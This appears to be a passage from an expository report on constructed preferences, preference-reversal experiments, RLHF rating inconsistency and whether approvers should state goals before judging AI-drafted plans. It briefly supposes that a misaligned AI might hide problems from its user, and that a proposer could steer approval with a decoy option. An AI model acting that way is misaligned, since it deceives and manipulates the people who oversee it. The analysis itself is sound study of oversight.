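# Constructed preferences and whether people judge plans better than they can specify them

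## Two ways to direct a plan, and three things that judging it can mean

The person who decides whether a plan goes ahead (the approver) can direct the person or AI system that drafts it (the proposer) at two points. Before any plan exists, the approver can write down goals, constraints and trade-offs, which are called stated criteria. After the drafts arrive, the approver can accept, reject or choose among them, which is called ex post approval ("ex post" means after the event).

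A familiar argument for ex post approval is that people judge plans better than they can specify them. Research on decision-making has found evidence for and against this. When people list their objectives, they leave out some that they accept as soon as someone shows them. But the options people see can also change what they prefer, which gives the proposer some influence over their judgment.

### From public administration to AI-drafted plans

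The choice between the two ways is older than AI. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) imagined an official in charge of policy on inflation. The official might begin by listing all the related values in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable business profit and the protection of small savings. The official would then have to make a huge calculation of how much each value is worth in terms of every other, before outlining the possible policies and looking for the one that best achieves these values overall. Alternatively, the official might start with the simple goal of keeping prices level, adjust it for a few other goals, and ignore the rest for now.

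The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a teaching summary of the article, describes the two approaches using Lindblom's names for them, root and branch. Officials who follow the root method clarify their values before they analyse policies. Under the branch method, they settle values and policies together and count a policy as good when analysts agree on it, even if those analysts disagree about its objective. This is close to ex post approval, except that Lindblom's official also drafts the policy, so there is no separate proposer.

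The decision analyst Ralph Keeney takes the opposite view in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. He calls it "backward" to identify alternatives and only then ask what they are for, because alternatives matter only as means to something a person values. He grants that going back and forth between alternatives and values is useful, but says the principle should be "values first".

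The same choice comes up when an AI system drafts the plan. In the plan mode of Claude Code, a programming assistant, the AI reads files and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can accept the plan, edit it directly, or send it back with requested changes. The system in *Waypoint* (2026) is similar. It starts programming only after the developer explicitly accepts the plan, and any feedback returns it to the drafting stage.

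Most arrangements combine the two ways. In the researcher Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, people give goals as prompts to several generative models, compare the diverse plans that come back, and discard most of them. AI systems help propose and evaluate plans, but "choice is a human function" (*Role Architectures*). The prompt already contains a few criteria. Cases differ in how much the approver decides before seeing the first draft and how much after.

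### A clinic that has to move

Suppose a clinic must move to new premises, and its manager receives two plans. Plan A costs £200,000 and closes the clinic for 10 days. Plan B costs £300,000 and closes it for 4. Plan B therefore costs £100,000 more and avoids 6 days of closure, which is about £16,667 per day. The manager should take B if they would pay more than that to avoid a day of closure, and A if they would pay less.

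To see this in general, let *r* be what the manager would pay to avoid one day of closure. The full cost of A is 200,000 + 10*r*, and the full cost of B is 300,000 + 4*r*. The two are equal when 6*r* = 100,000. In thousands of pounds:

| Value of avoiding one closed day | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 + 100 = 300 | 300 + 40 = 340 | A |
| 16.667 | 200 + 166.7 = 366.7 | 300 + 66.7 = 366.7 | Neither |
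| 20 | 200 + 200 = 400 | 300 + 80 = 380 | B |

The number *r* is a trade-off rate, which is how much of one thing a person will give up for a unit of another. Lindblom's official would have needed many such rates. The clinic manager needs only one, but has never had to set it. Accounts can supply part of the answer, such as the income the clinic loses when it shuts, but they contain no price for a patient's worry over a postponed appointment.

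Even a single rate is easy to get wrong, because it assigns every closed day the same cost. Both plans close the clinic for at least 4 days, so the choice depends only on days 5 to 10. If patients can wait a week without harm but not much longer, the manager might put the cost of days 5 to 7 at nothing and of days 8 to 10 at £40,000 each. The six days would then cost £120,000 in total, making B the better plan. But if asked in advance what a day of closure costs, the same manager might think of the first day, answer £5,000, and so commit the clinic to A.

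The manager also hasn't considered that patients must travel to the new premises, and that some journeys may get longer. If the two plans lead to different addresses, the comparison should include travel time, and being careful about *r* doesn't make up for leaving it out.

### Preferences and ways of asking for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, in which somebody ranks one thing against another in value. "The manager prefers B to A" is therefore a statement about the manager. It differs from "B is good", which doesn't compare B with anything, and from "B will finish on time", which is a matter of fact.

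A person can have preferences about single aspects of a plan and about the plan as a whole. The manager prefers A on cost and B on closure, and has to combine the two preferences. One method is to convert everything into money, as in the table. Another is to weigh the aspects intuitively, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls practical but poor at ensuring consistency. An approver makes a holistic judgement when they judge an option as a whole, without scoring it on separate criteria and combining the scores by a rule. Approvers can do this quickly and without a figure for *r*.

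The option set is the group of options that a person sees together when choosing. The manager's set is A and B. There are many other ways to move a clinic, but the manager will not weigh a plan that the proposer has left out.

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express a preference. One can ask the manager to choose between A and B, to rate each out of ten, or to put a price on the difference. Theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking will yield the same order of preference, a requirement decision theorists call procedure invariance. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, the psychologists Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compare this to weighing. To find the heavier of two stones, one can put them on opposite pans of a balance, or weigh each separately on a scale and compare the readings. With stones, both methods give the same order. Choosing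 between two plans is like using the balance, and pricing them is like using the scale.

The requirement would fail in the clinic if the manager picked B when shown both plans, but gave an answer that favoured A when asked separately for the most that the clinic should pay to cut the closure from 10 days to 4. An answer of £80,000 would favour A, because it is about £13,333 a day, which is below the turning point. The plans are the same in both questions, and an observer would have no obvious reason to trust one answer over the other as a guide to which plan the manager really prefers.

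Theorists also hold that a preference should stay the same when only the wording changes, for example from "closed for 10 days" to "open again on day 11". Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, explains that without both kinds of stability, nobody can represent a person's preferences as maximizing a single quantity, which economists call utility. Slovic concluded that people often form their preferences during elicitation. Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in a book also titled *The Construction of Preference*, apply this view to law, marketing and environmental policy, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) extends it to the human ratings used to train AI models. A preference that a person forms in this way, and did not hold beforehand, is called a constructed preference.

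### Recognising, choosing and predicting

The phrase "people judge better than they specify" conflates three abilities: recognising which objectives matter to oneself, choosing the plan one prefers, and predicting which plan will work.

A recognised objective is one that a person omits from their own list but marks as relevant when shown it. For example, the manager who never listed travel time may notice a bus route in one of the drafts and immediately say that travel time matters. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote earlier researchers' warning that people may tackle the wrong problem, using objectives that would not be the most critical to them on reflection. Researchers can test for recognition without a plan, by comparing what people list unaided with what they mark on a fuller list. They should also check that people are not marking every objective that sounds respectable. If a printed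 checklist would have reminded the manager of travel time just as well, the fact that they recognised it in a draft is a reason to use checklists, but only a weak reason to wait for drafts.

Choosing is harder to test, because the standard is the chooser's own. If the manager prefers B, no measurement of the building can show that preference is mistaken. Researchers can instead test whether the choice is stable, meaning that the manager still picks B when they ask the question in another form, add another plan to the options, or ask again a month later. They can also ask whether the manager stands by the choice after thinking it over. Ex post approval is better only if choices made by looking at drafts do better on such tests than choices that follow from a rate the manager set beforehand.

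Prediction concerns facts, so a person can get it wrong. Plan B is meant to reopen the clinic after 4 days. If the work will actually take 7, B's extra £100,000 buys only 3 days, the turning point rises to about £33,333 a day, and a manager who values a day at £20,000 should choose A (a total of £400,000, against £440,000 for B). A manager who believed the 4-day estimate would have approved the worse plan, despite having a complete list of objectives and a firm rate. Evidence about prediction has to come from outcomes, and it is hard to collect because nobody carries out the rejected plan.

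One design goal in *Waypoint* could support this ability in particular, which is that each plan should distinguish premises backed by evidence from those the AI merely asserts. Such labels could help the manager doubt the 4 days, but they wouldn't help settle what a day is worth.

Choosing and predicting overlap in one respect. *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (March, 1978) describes rational choice as two guesses, one about uncertain consequences and one about the chooser's own future preferences. The manager who approves A today is guessing how they will feel about a closed clinic on day 9, when patients are telephoning. That guess can be wrong even if the builders keep to their timetable.

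Each ability therefore needs its own evidence. A manager might see immediately that travel time matters, yet switch between A and B whenever the wording changes and believe any timetable a builder offers. Proof that people recognise forgotten objectives would not show whether they can spot an optimistic schedule, and a good record of spotting such schedules would not show that their preferences are stable.

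### Finding out what matters, or coming to want it

Before seeing the plans, the manager had no rate for weighing a day of closure against other concerns. After comparing plans A and B for an hour, the manager is sure that B is right. Seeing the plans may have helped the manager discover what already mattered, or it may have shaped what the manager wanted.

A person who cannot yet rank two options has incomplete preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways in which the gap might close. Sometimes only one ranking can fill it, and the person reaches that ranking through reflection or better information. If the manager's gap is like this, the plans helped the manager think, and any fair presentation would eventually have led to B. In other cases several rankings could fill the gap equally well, and nothing about the person determines in advance which one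 will. The manager might then have chosen A if the proposer had drafted the plans differently, and would have felt just as sure. There may also be gaps that no reflection closes, because the person cannot weigh the goods at stake against each other.

Slovic opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had used for the same purpose. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, and another calls them as they are. The last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If the manager's values already exist, as body temperature does before anyone measures it, the task is to measure them accurately, and drafts may help with that more than a blank sheet of paper. If the manager's values form only when the manager judges a plan, the proposer helps shape them. A proposer who wanted B approved could present it beside a plan C that costs £500,000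 and closes the clinic for 3 days, and the manager might find B reasonable without ever asking what a day was worth.

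## Whether preferences are built when people are asked or discovered through experience

If the clinic manager already knows what a day of closure is worth, any sound way of asking should produce the same ranking of plans A and B. Psychologists have tested this idea since the late 1960s, mostly with small gambles, which have only a few parts that an experimenter can vary one at a time. The ranking often changes with how the question is asked. Researchers still disagree about what this means, partly because people who answer inconsistently at first may become more consistent with practice.

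### Two bets worth the same

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, ran the test in a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. Slovic later used one of their pairs of bets as his main example.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips |
| $ bet | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips |

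The P bet offers a high probability of a modest prize, and the $ bet a small chance of a large one. To find a bet's expected value, which is its average result over many plays, one multiplies each outcome by its chance and adds the results:

- P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips
- $ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips

Someone who cared only about the long-run average would have no reason to prefer either bet. The gamblers first chose which bet they would rather play, and they split about equally. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88% asked more for the $ bet. Among those who had chosen the P bet, 87% asked more for the $ bet, so they preferred one bet when choosing and the other when pricing. This is called a preference reversal. The two percentages are so close that knowing which bet a gambler chose barely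 helped predict which one they would price higher.

A person who sticks to such answers can lose money without ever gambling. Suppose someone values the $ bet at 15 chips and the P bet at 9, but would rather play the P bet. An experimenter sells them the $ bet for 15 chips, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for 9. The person now has no bet and 6 fewer chips, and the experimenter can repeat the cycle, which economists call a money pump.

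The effect first appeared in the laboratory. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a P bet, with a high chance of a small win, and a $ bet, with a lower chance of a larger win. After about an hour of other work, the students gave a selling price for each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the P bet, 127 students (73%) set a higher price for the $ bet. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because careless errors should have produced about as many reversals in the opposite direction. Of all responses, 42.5% combined a choice of the P bet with a higher price for the $ bet, and only 3.1% did the opposite. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether they reversed or were consistent.

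Part of the effect comes from asking people for selling prices. In the first experiment, students' selling prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 more than expected value. When a different group stated the most they would pay to play such bets, their offers averaged slightly less than expected value, and reversals were less common. Collins and James (2015) note that experimenters usually compare choices with selling prices, so the best-known reversal rates come from a procedure that makes reversals more likely.

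The reversals persisted when real money was at stake. In a further experiment, 14 students received careful individual instructions, made each decision three times with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets for cash. Six reversed whenever they could and five did so sometimes. The experimenters then tried to talk these 11 out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after hearing how the money pump worked, and two insisted that their original answers were what they really felt.

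### Attempts to explain the reversals away

Economists had good reason to doubt these results, since their theories assume that people rank their options and choose the highest-ranked one. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) ran experiments openly designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They started from 13 criticisms and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks, and had economists run the sessions. They were surprised to find that the reversals remained.

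Slovic reviews later studies that tried stronger measures. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) raised the stakes and made one bet in each pair worth more on average than the other, so that a mistake would cost participants money. Reilly (1982) put the money on a desk in front of the participants. Reilly's reversal rate was somewhat lower than Grether and Plott's, but a substantial number of people still reversed their preferences in both of the later studies.

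A reversal can arise in two ways. The person's preferences may go round in a circle, or choosing and pricing may produce different rankings. Tversky, Slovic and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1990) separated these possibilities by adding a sure payment that lay between a person's two prices. The gambler who priced the P bet at 9 chips and the $ bet at 15 might also have to choose between each bet and a sure 12 chips:

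- If they take the 12 chips over the $ bet, their price of 15 was too high by the standard of their own choices.
- If they would rather play the P bet than take the 12 chips, their price of 9 was too low by the same standard.
- If they prefer the $ bet to 12 chips, 12 chips to the P bet, and the P bet to the $ bet, their preferences are circular.

Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals. Only a tenth of the reversals were circular, while overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two-thirds. Most people who reversed therefore chose consistently but set prices that didn't match their choices. Slovic adds that "overpricing" is only a label and does not mean that the choice was the true preference and the price a mistake. An approver could likewise choose consistently among drafts and still contradict the trade-off rate they would have written down beforehand.

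### Why the question changes the answer

One explanation, which psychologists call scale compatibility, is that people give more weight to information in the same units as their answer. Someone pricing a bet tends to start with the prize, which is already in chips, and adjust downwards for everything else. To reach the bet's expected value, they need to come down only 3 chips from the P bet's prize of 12, but 70 from the $ bet's prize of 79. People who stop adjusting too early will therefore overprice the $ bet much more than the P bet.

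Several findings support this. In the 1971 study, a relatively larger prize on the $ bet led people to price it higher but did not affect their choices, so those pairs produced more reversals. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) replaced some cash prizes with others such as a week of free films or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Schkade and Johnson (1989) tracked how long people looked at each part of a bet on a screen. People who reversed spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who did not reverse showed little difference.

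Preferences can reverse even when no risk is involved. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment. But when people stated the immediate sum they would accept in place of each, 75% put a higher price on the later payment.

Choosing has its own bias towards the most important attribute. In a 1975 experiment, Slovic asked people to adjust pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they considered both equally good. In a later session, the same people chose between the options they had made equal. If the options had really been equal to them, they should have picked each about as often, but they tended to pick the one that was better on the attribute they considered more important.

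Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called this the prominence effect and found it in a problem about road safety. Programme X saved more lives than programme Y, at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67% took X. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Somebody who answered that X would match Y at $40 million must have preferred Y, because X actually cost $55 million. Judged by these answers, only 4% favoured X. People can justify choosing X by saying that it saves more lives, without deciding how much a life is worth, but they have to decide that to fill in the missing figure.

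Some attributes are also hard to judge without a comparison. The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but a torn cover is plainly a defect. A student in the 1971 study similarly said that the worth of the $ bet had changed when priced by itself because "it wasn't being compared with something".

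This is a reason to show an approver several drafts together. The clinic manager may not know whether a 10-day closure is long until they see a plan with a 4-day closure. But the comparison can also draw attention to a difference that matters less once one of the plans is in effect.

Psychologists disagree about what causes preference reversals. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found data that did not fit the theory that the type of question only changes how much weight people give each attribute. Their results suggested that people combine the same attributes by different rules. Under some conditions, people seemed to add their sense of the probability to their sense of the prize when rating a bet's attractiveness, but multiply the two when pricing it. On this account, the underlying valuations stay the same while the answers change, so a reversal doesn't prove that people lack stable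 values.

### How much people bring to the question

In a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out a range of views about what people have in mind before anyone asks. At one end are articulated values, where people already have an answer to the specific question and the researcher needs to ask it clearly. At the other end are basic values, where people hold only a few general commitments, such as wanting to be fair or to avoid harm, and have to work out what these imply for the case at hand. Between the two, people have firm views about some parts of a question and none about others.

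The clinic manager is somewhere in between, sure that shorter closures and lower costs are better but with no rate for trading one against the other. Asked for the rate on a questionnaire, the manager will still give a number, but the number won't show whether the manager had it in mind beforehand.

The strongest evidence for constructed preferences is that the reversals are predictable. Researchers can say in advance which option will gain when they change the question, and they can design pairs of options to produce a reversal. If people had complete rankings and merely reported them badly, their errors should be scattered. The effects also extend well beyond casino bets. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer. As Slovic reports, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer, so their ranking depended on which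 question they were asked.

Some theorists go further. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that people may have nothing to maximise, because no calculation can combine their many different goals. Krantz argued that people solve problems as they come, and that they are right to. If so, the manager has no true trade-off rate for even a more careful questionnaire to find.

### Preferences that emerge with practice

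Supporters of the opposing view point out that most of these experiments observe people who are new to the task. The economist Charles Plott called this view the "discovered preference hypothesis" in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel summarise it as the claim that people behave inconsistently when they first meet an unfamiliar task but discover stable preferences with enough practice. Plott did not dismiss the evidence for reversals, which he had helped to show in 1979 were robust, but his hypothesis treats early reversals as a stage in learning.

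Some experiments support the idea that people discover their preferences through experience. Slovic's own review reports that Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *Preference Discovery*, which develops Plott's idea into an economic model, points to experiments in which researchers assigned a value to an item and participants could converge on that value through repeated choices. Bidding errors and the gap between buying and selling prices also often shrink with practice.

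Repetition alone may not be enough for people to discover their preferences. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, compared a task in which individuals named prices on their own with an auction in which the second-best bid set the price. The two gave similar results in the first round but different ones by the fifth. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) studied the Allais paradox, an inconsistency in choices between gambles, and found that it declined with practice only when people saw the results of their choices. Ferreira and Gravel call the overall evidence for the hypothesis that people discover their preferences through experience mixed.

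It is also unclear whether traders in the markets learned anything about their own tastes, since a trader who keeps losing money by stating mismatched prices has a reason to make them match either way. Experiments with assigned values leave the same doubt, because the researcher supplies the preference that participants "discover".

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson (2008) defended stable preferences in a different way, arguing that people have inherent preferences, or dispositions to like or dislike something that may lie dormant until they encounter it. Somebody may be disposed to enjoy a food they have never tasted or a product that nobody has yet invented. Experiments on constructed preferences usually ask people to choose between a few described options, where the setting has the most influence. As people use what they have chosen, their enjoyment of it depends less and less on how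 a questionnaire presented it. Simonson's argument is more plausible for a chair or a meal than for a plan, because the person approving a plan usually sees only a description. A manager may have a strong inherent dislike of working in a half-open clinic but not discover it until the second day of the move.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tried to find out what kind of experience makes preferences settle. Most people have no views about annoying noises that pay money, so the researchers used these with 84 students. Each sound had a loudness, a length and a payment. The students began with 20 trials, in one of four groups:

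- One group only read descriptions of the sounds.
- Another read the descriptions and heard the sounds.
- Another made easy choices between two sounds that differed only in payment, and heard the one they picked.
- The last made hard choices, in which a better payment might mean a louder or longer noise, and heard the one they picked.

All the students then made 45 further choices between pairs of new sounds, hearing the chosen sound each time, and then divided 100 points among the sounds to show how much they liked them. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a choice as a violation if the student later gave the chosen sound fewer points than the rejected one. Among students who had begun by reading and listening, the violation rate fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine.

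Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that hard choices stabilised preferences fastest. The support is weak, because none of their planned between-group comparisons of total violations was statistically significant. Their evidence about confidence is better. Students who started with easy choices felt significantly surer of their later preferences than students who started with hard ones, but their preferences showed no sign of being more stable. These students may have taken the ease of their early choices as evidence that they knew what they wanted.

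In another of their experiments, 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. As they made more choices, they grew faster, and more confident about how much price, capacity and power mattered. The share of choices that contradicted their later ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Choosing at random would have contradicted the ratings about two-thirds of the time. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, which could account for some of the improvement.

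People may build a preference early on and then keep to it, so stability alone doesn't show that they discovered it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, also with unpleasant sounds. They first asked some people whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Those who heard the higher figure then demanded more money, and the difference persisted over repeated rounds. Both groups asked for more when a sound lasted longer, so each person's prices were consistent even though an arbitrary number had helped set their level.

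Experience can also change what a person likes. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of beer drinkers, who often start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. They may have discovered a taste for bitterness, or drinking beer may have given them one, but their choices would look the same either way.

### Two meanings of "constructed"

Part of the dispute comes from the word "constructed". Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2010), in *Values and preferences*, point out that it can mean that a preference changes with the context, or that a person calculates it while judging or choosing. They argue that preferences are always constructed in the first sense, because context affects nearly every part of a judgement. In the second sense, how far a preference is constructed depends on the person's goals, mental limits and experience.

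How much a person calculates when forming a preference is separate from how much the preference depends on context. Suppose the clinic manager works out a rate for closed days from lost income, staff wages and the number of urgent appointments. The manager has calculated a new preference, but a different form of question might not change it much, because the inputs are firm. A manager who always prefers whichever plan comes first on the page has calculated very little, yet that preference depends entirely on the order of the plans.

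Constructing a preference doesn't have to be irrational either. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, accepts that people are wrong to prefer a treatment that "cures 80%" to the same treatment when it "fails to cure 20%". But she argues that people often have no complete and stable ranking of what they want, and that this can be reasonable. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) made the related point that rough methods of pricing a bet save effort and may do little harm, provided that the world isn't designed to exploit them. Someone approving a plan can't assume this condition holds if the proposer wants a particular plan to win.

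Separating these meanings removes much of the disagreement. Plott's hypothesis allows for inconsistent first answers, and Slovic acknowledges that markets can remove reversals. Both sides can accept that people calculate. They still disagree about whether all fair presentations would lead the same person to the same preference. The experiment with 10 and 50 cents suggests that they sometimes would not, at least when people have little idea what something should cost.

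The answer affects what a proposer owes an approver. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about medical consent. Under shared decision-making, the doctor supplies information and the patient decides, which is supposed to protect the patient's autonomy. MacLean argued that if patients form their preferences while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor is helping to form them and cannot claim to be only an adviser. He thought that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. (Later work proposes standards for doing it well.)

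### Ratings used to train AI models

The dispute has reached AI because developers use people's ratings as a record of what people value. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare or score a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether these judgements are preferences at all, and divide annotators' responses into four types.

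To illustrate the types, they looked at cases in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of AI conversations, where one annotator had scored exactly the same exchange more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and classified each one:

| Type of response | What it means | Example of one annotator's scores | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
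| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but answers anyway | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine greeting | 57% |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | The score comes from confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | 9% |
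| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, which may not have settled yet | 63 and 85 for an AI agreeing with a political statement | 2% |

The last column covers only inconsistent answers, so 2% is not the share of all ratings that are genuine. When the same person rated two near-identical items in PRISM, the ratings differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of pairs. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content could give someone a reason for a preference. Their distinction is still useful because constructed preferences, unlike non-attitudes, carry some information about what the annotator cares about.

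A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI would be. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. In their analysis, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were on average 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. In the introduction, however, they report 13.2 points as the change in mean ratings from removing the inconsistent annotators. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

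Averaging ratings therefore doesn't remove the effects of inconsistency. But the consistent annotators aren't necessarily right. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves, so the scale may produce some of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering annotators would improve reward models, which learn to predict human judgements.

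They also concede that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that annotators probably do have stable preferences where one output is clearly better. This matters for approving plans. Their own figures come from scores on a scale, not head-to-head choices, so they don't measure how stable such choices are. The research on gambles suggests that choices would be more orderly than prices, but would lean towards whichever attribute is easiest to defend.

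### Familiar choices and hard trade-offs

Each view describes some situations well. Hoeffler and Ariely contrast two parents buying a pushchair. A first-time parent wonders whether a heavier one is more stable or just harder to handle. A parent who has owned a heavy one knows they want a light one and looks only at those. The discovered-preference view fits the experienced parent, who learned this preference by using a pushchair. The first-time parent is forming a preference in the shop, and the selection on display may influence it.

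The difficulty of the trade-off also matters. If one plan for the clinic is both cheaper and quicker, the manager needs no trade-off rate, and even one who has never moved a clinic will prefer that plan under almost any way of asking. The reversal experiments mostly used bets of nearly equal value, where a small change in weight can change the winner, so they probably overstate how often a preference would reverse when one option is much better. However, reversals persisted in Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel's unequal pairs, so the effect is not confined to exact ties.

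Choosing between Plans A and B is an unfamiliar decision with a hard trade-off. Most managers will move a clinic once or twice in a career, and they experience only the closure they approved, so they get little of the feedback they need to discover their preferences. Some of their preferences are still firm. The gamblers in these experiments presumably all wanted better odds and bigger prizes however the experimenter asked, but how much of one they would give up for the other varied. The clinic manager must similarly decide how much weight to give a closed day, whether they write it down first or choose between the drafts.

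## The case for approving drafted plans and the case for stating goals first

People who accept that approvers often form their preferences when asked about them disagree about what approvers should do first. Some say approvers should wait for drafts, which give them something concrete to form a preference about. Others say approvers should write down their goals first, because whoever drafts the plans decides what the approver will react to.

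### Choosing values and policies together

Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, restated the argument of his 1959 article with the example of someone buying a car. The buyer may care about speed, status, novelty and looks. In theory, they could first decide which mix of these they want and then find the car that best provides it. Lindblom thought that buyers make both choices at once. They would struggle to describe the mix they prefer, except by pointing to the car they bought and the ones they turned down. Some values also occur to them late, such as looks, which soon matter once they are considering a car but aren't why they started thinking about one.

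Lindblom saw officials in the same position. Many analysts find it very hard to say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they see policies that offer slightly different amounts of each. Officials then weigh values "at the margin", comparing a little more of one with a little less of another. Likewise, the clinic manager only has to decide whether avoiding six days of closure is worth £100,000, not whether money matters more than access to care.

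He also doubted that anyone could fully rank values first. The US federal budget ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings, and no person or committee could make all the comparisons such a ranking would require. If officials had to agree on the purpose of a sales tax first, they might never pass it, even if they all supported it for their own reasons.

Analysts who follow this method neglect important outcomes, policies and values, according to the University of Utah summary. Lindblom's defence was that other people will speak up for what one official ignores. He imagined a president whose advisers plan new highways with defence, congestion and economic development in mind. In Congress, the states and the toll-road authorities defend their own interests. Years later, churches notice that people go driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back. Lindblom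 was also describing a long series of choices, each only slightly different from existing policy. His argument is therefore weaker for a clinic manager who moves the clinic once and may be the only person reviewing the plans.

March questioned whether goals come before choices and suggested that people sometimes discover their goals by acting. NYU Stern's *The Technology of Foolishness*, a teaching summary, lists the "pre-existence of purpose" among the beliefs that March thought modern society takes on faith. His 1978 article opens with a student's question, as March recalls it, about whether the procedures of decision theory might make people's decisions worse. The procedures could do this if they made people commit to goals too early.

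However, learning by acting is different from learning by reading a draft. Lindblom's official expects to learn about values from the experience of pursuing and enjoying them, which a draft doesn't provide. A manager who tried closing one department for two days would learn more, in March's sense, than one who compared plans A and B for a week.

### Approval as a way to direct an AI agent

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using approval in place of goals in *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 Arbital essay. A goal-directed agent looks for actions that will achieve its goal. The essay instead describes an AI agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each action "if he considered it at length". Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating, meaning the average over everything Arthur is unsure about.

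The main attraction of relying on approval is that nobody has to settle everything in advance. In Christiano's example, an AI called Arthur responds to an unforeseen situation in whatever way its user, Hugh, would most approve of, so Hugh needn't decide until the situation arises. An AI with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake, and might have reason to hide problems from its user. By contrast, Christiano expected that if Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave half-heartedly but wouldn't work against him.

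The drawback is that Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so the weaker judge limits the result. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by imagining that Hugh had more time, powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. This kind of approval is a much higher standard than a busy manager's verdict on two drafts. Christiano also worried that very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities, so he preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours.

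Good approval also takes more than a yes or no. In another of the Arbital essay's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by rating actions according to how good or bad their outcomes are. If he would give a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has a higher one, so Arthur takes it. To set these ratings, Hugh has to decide how much worse a collapse is than a delay, and approval was supposed to spare him from working out such trade-off rates.

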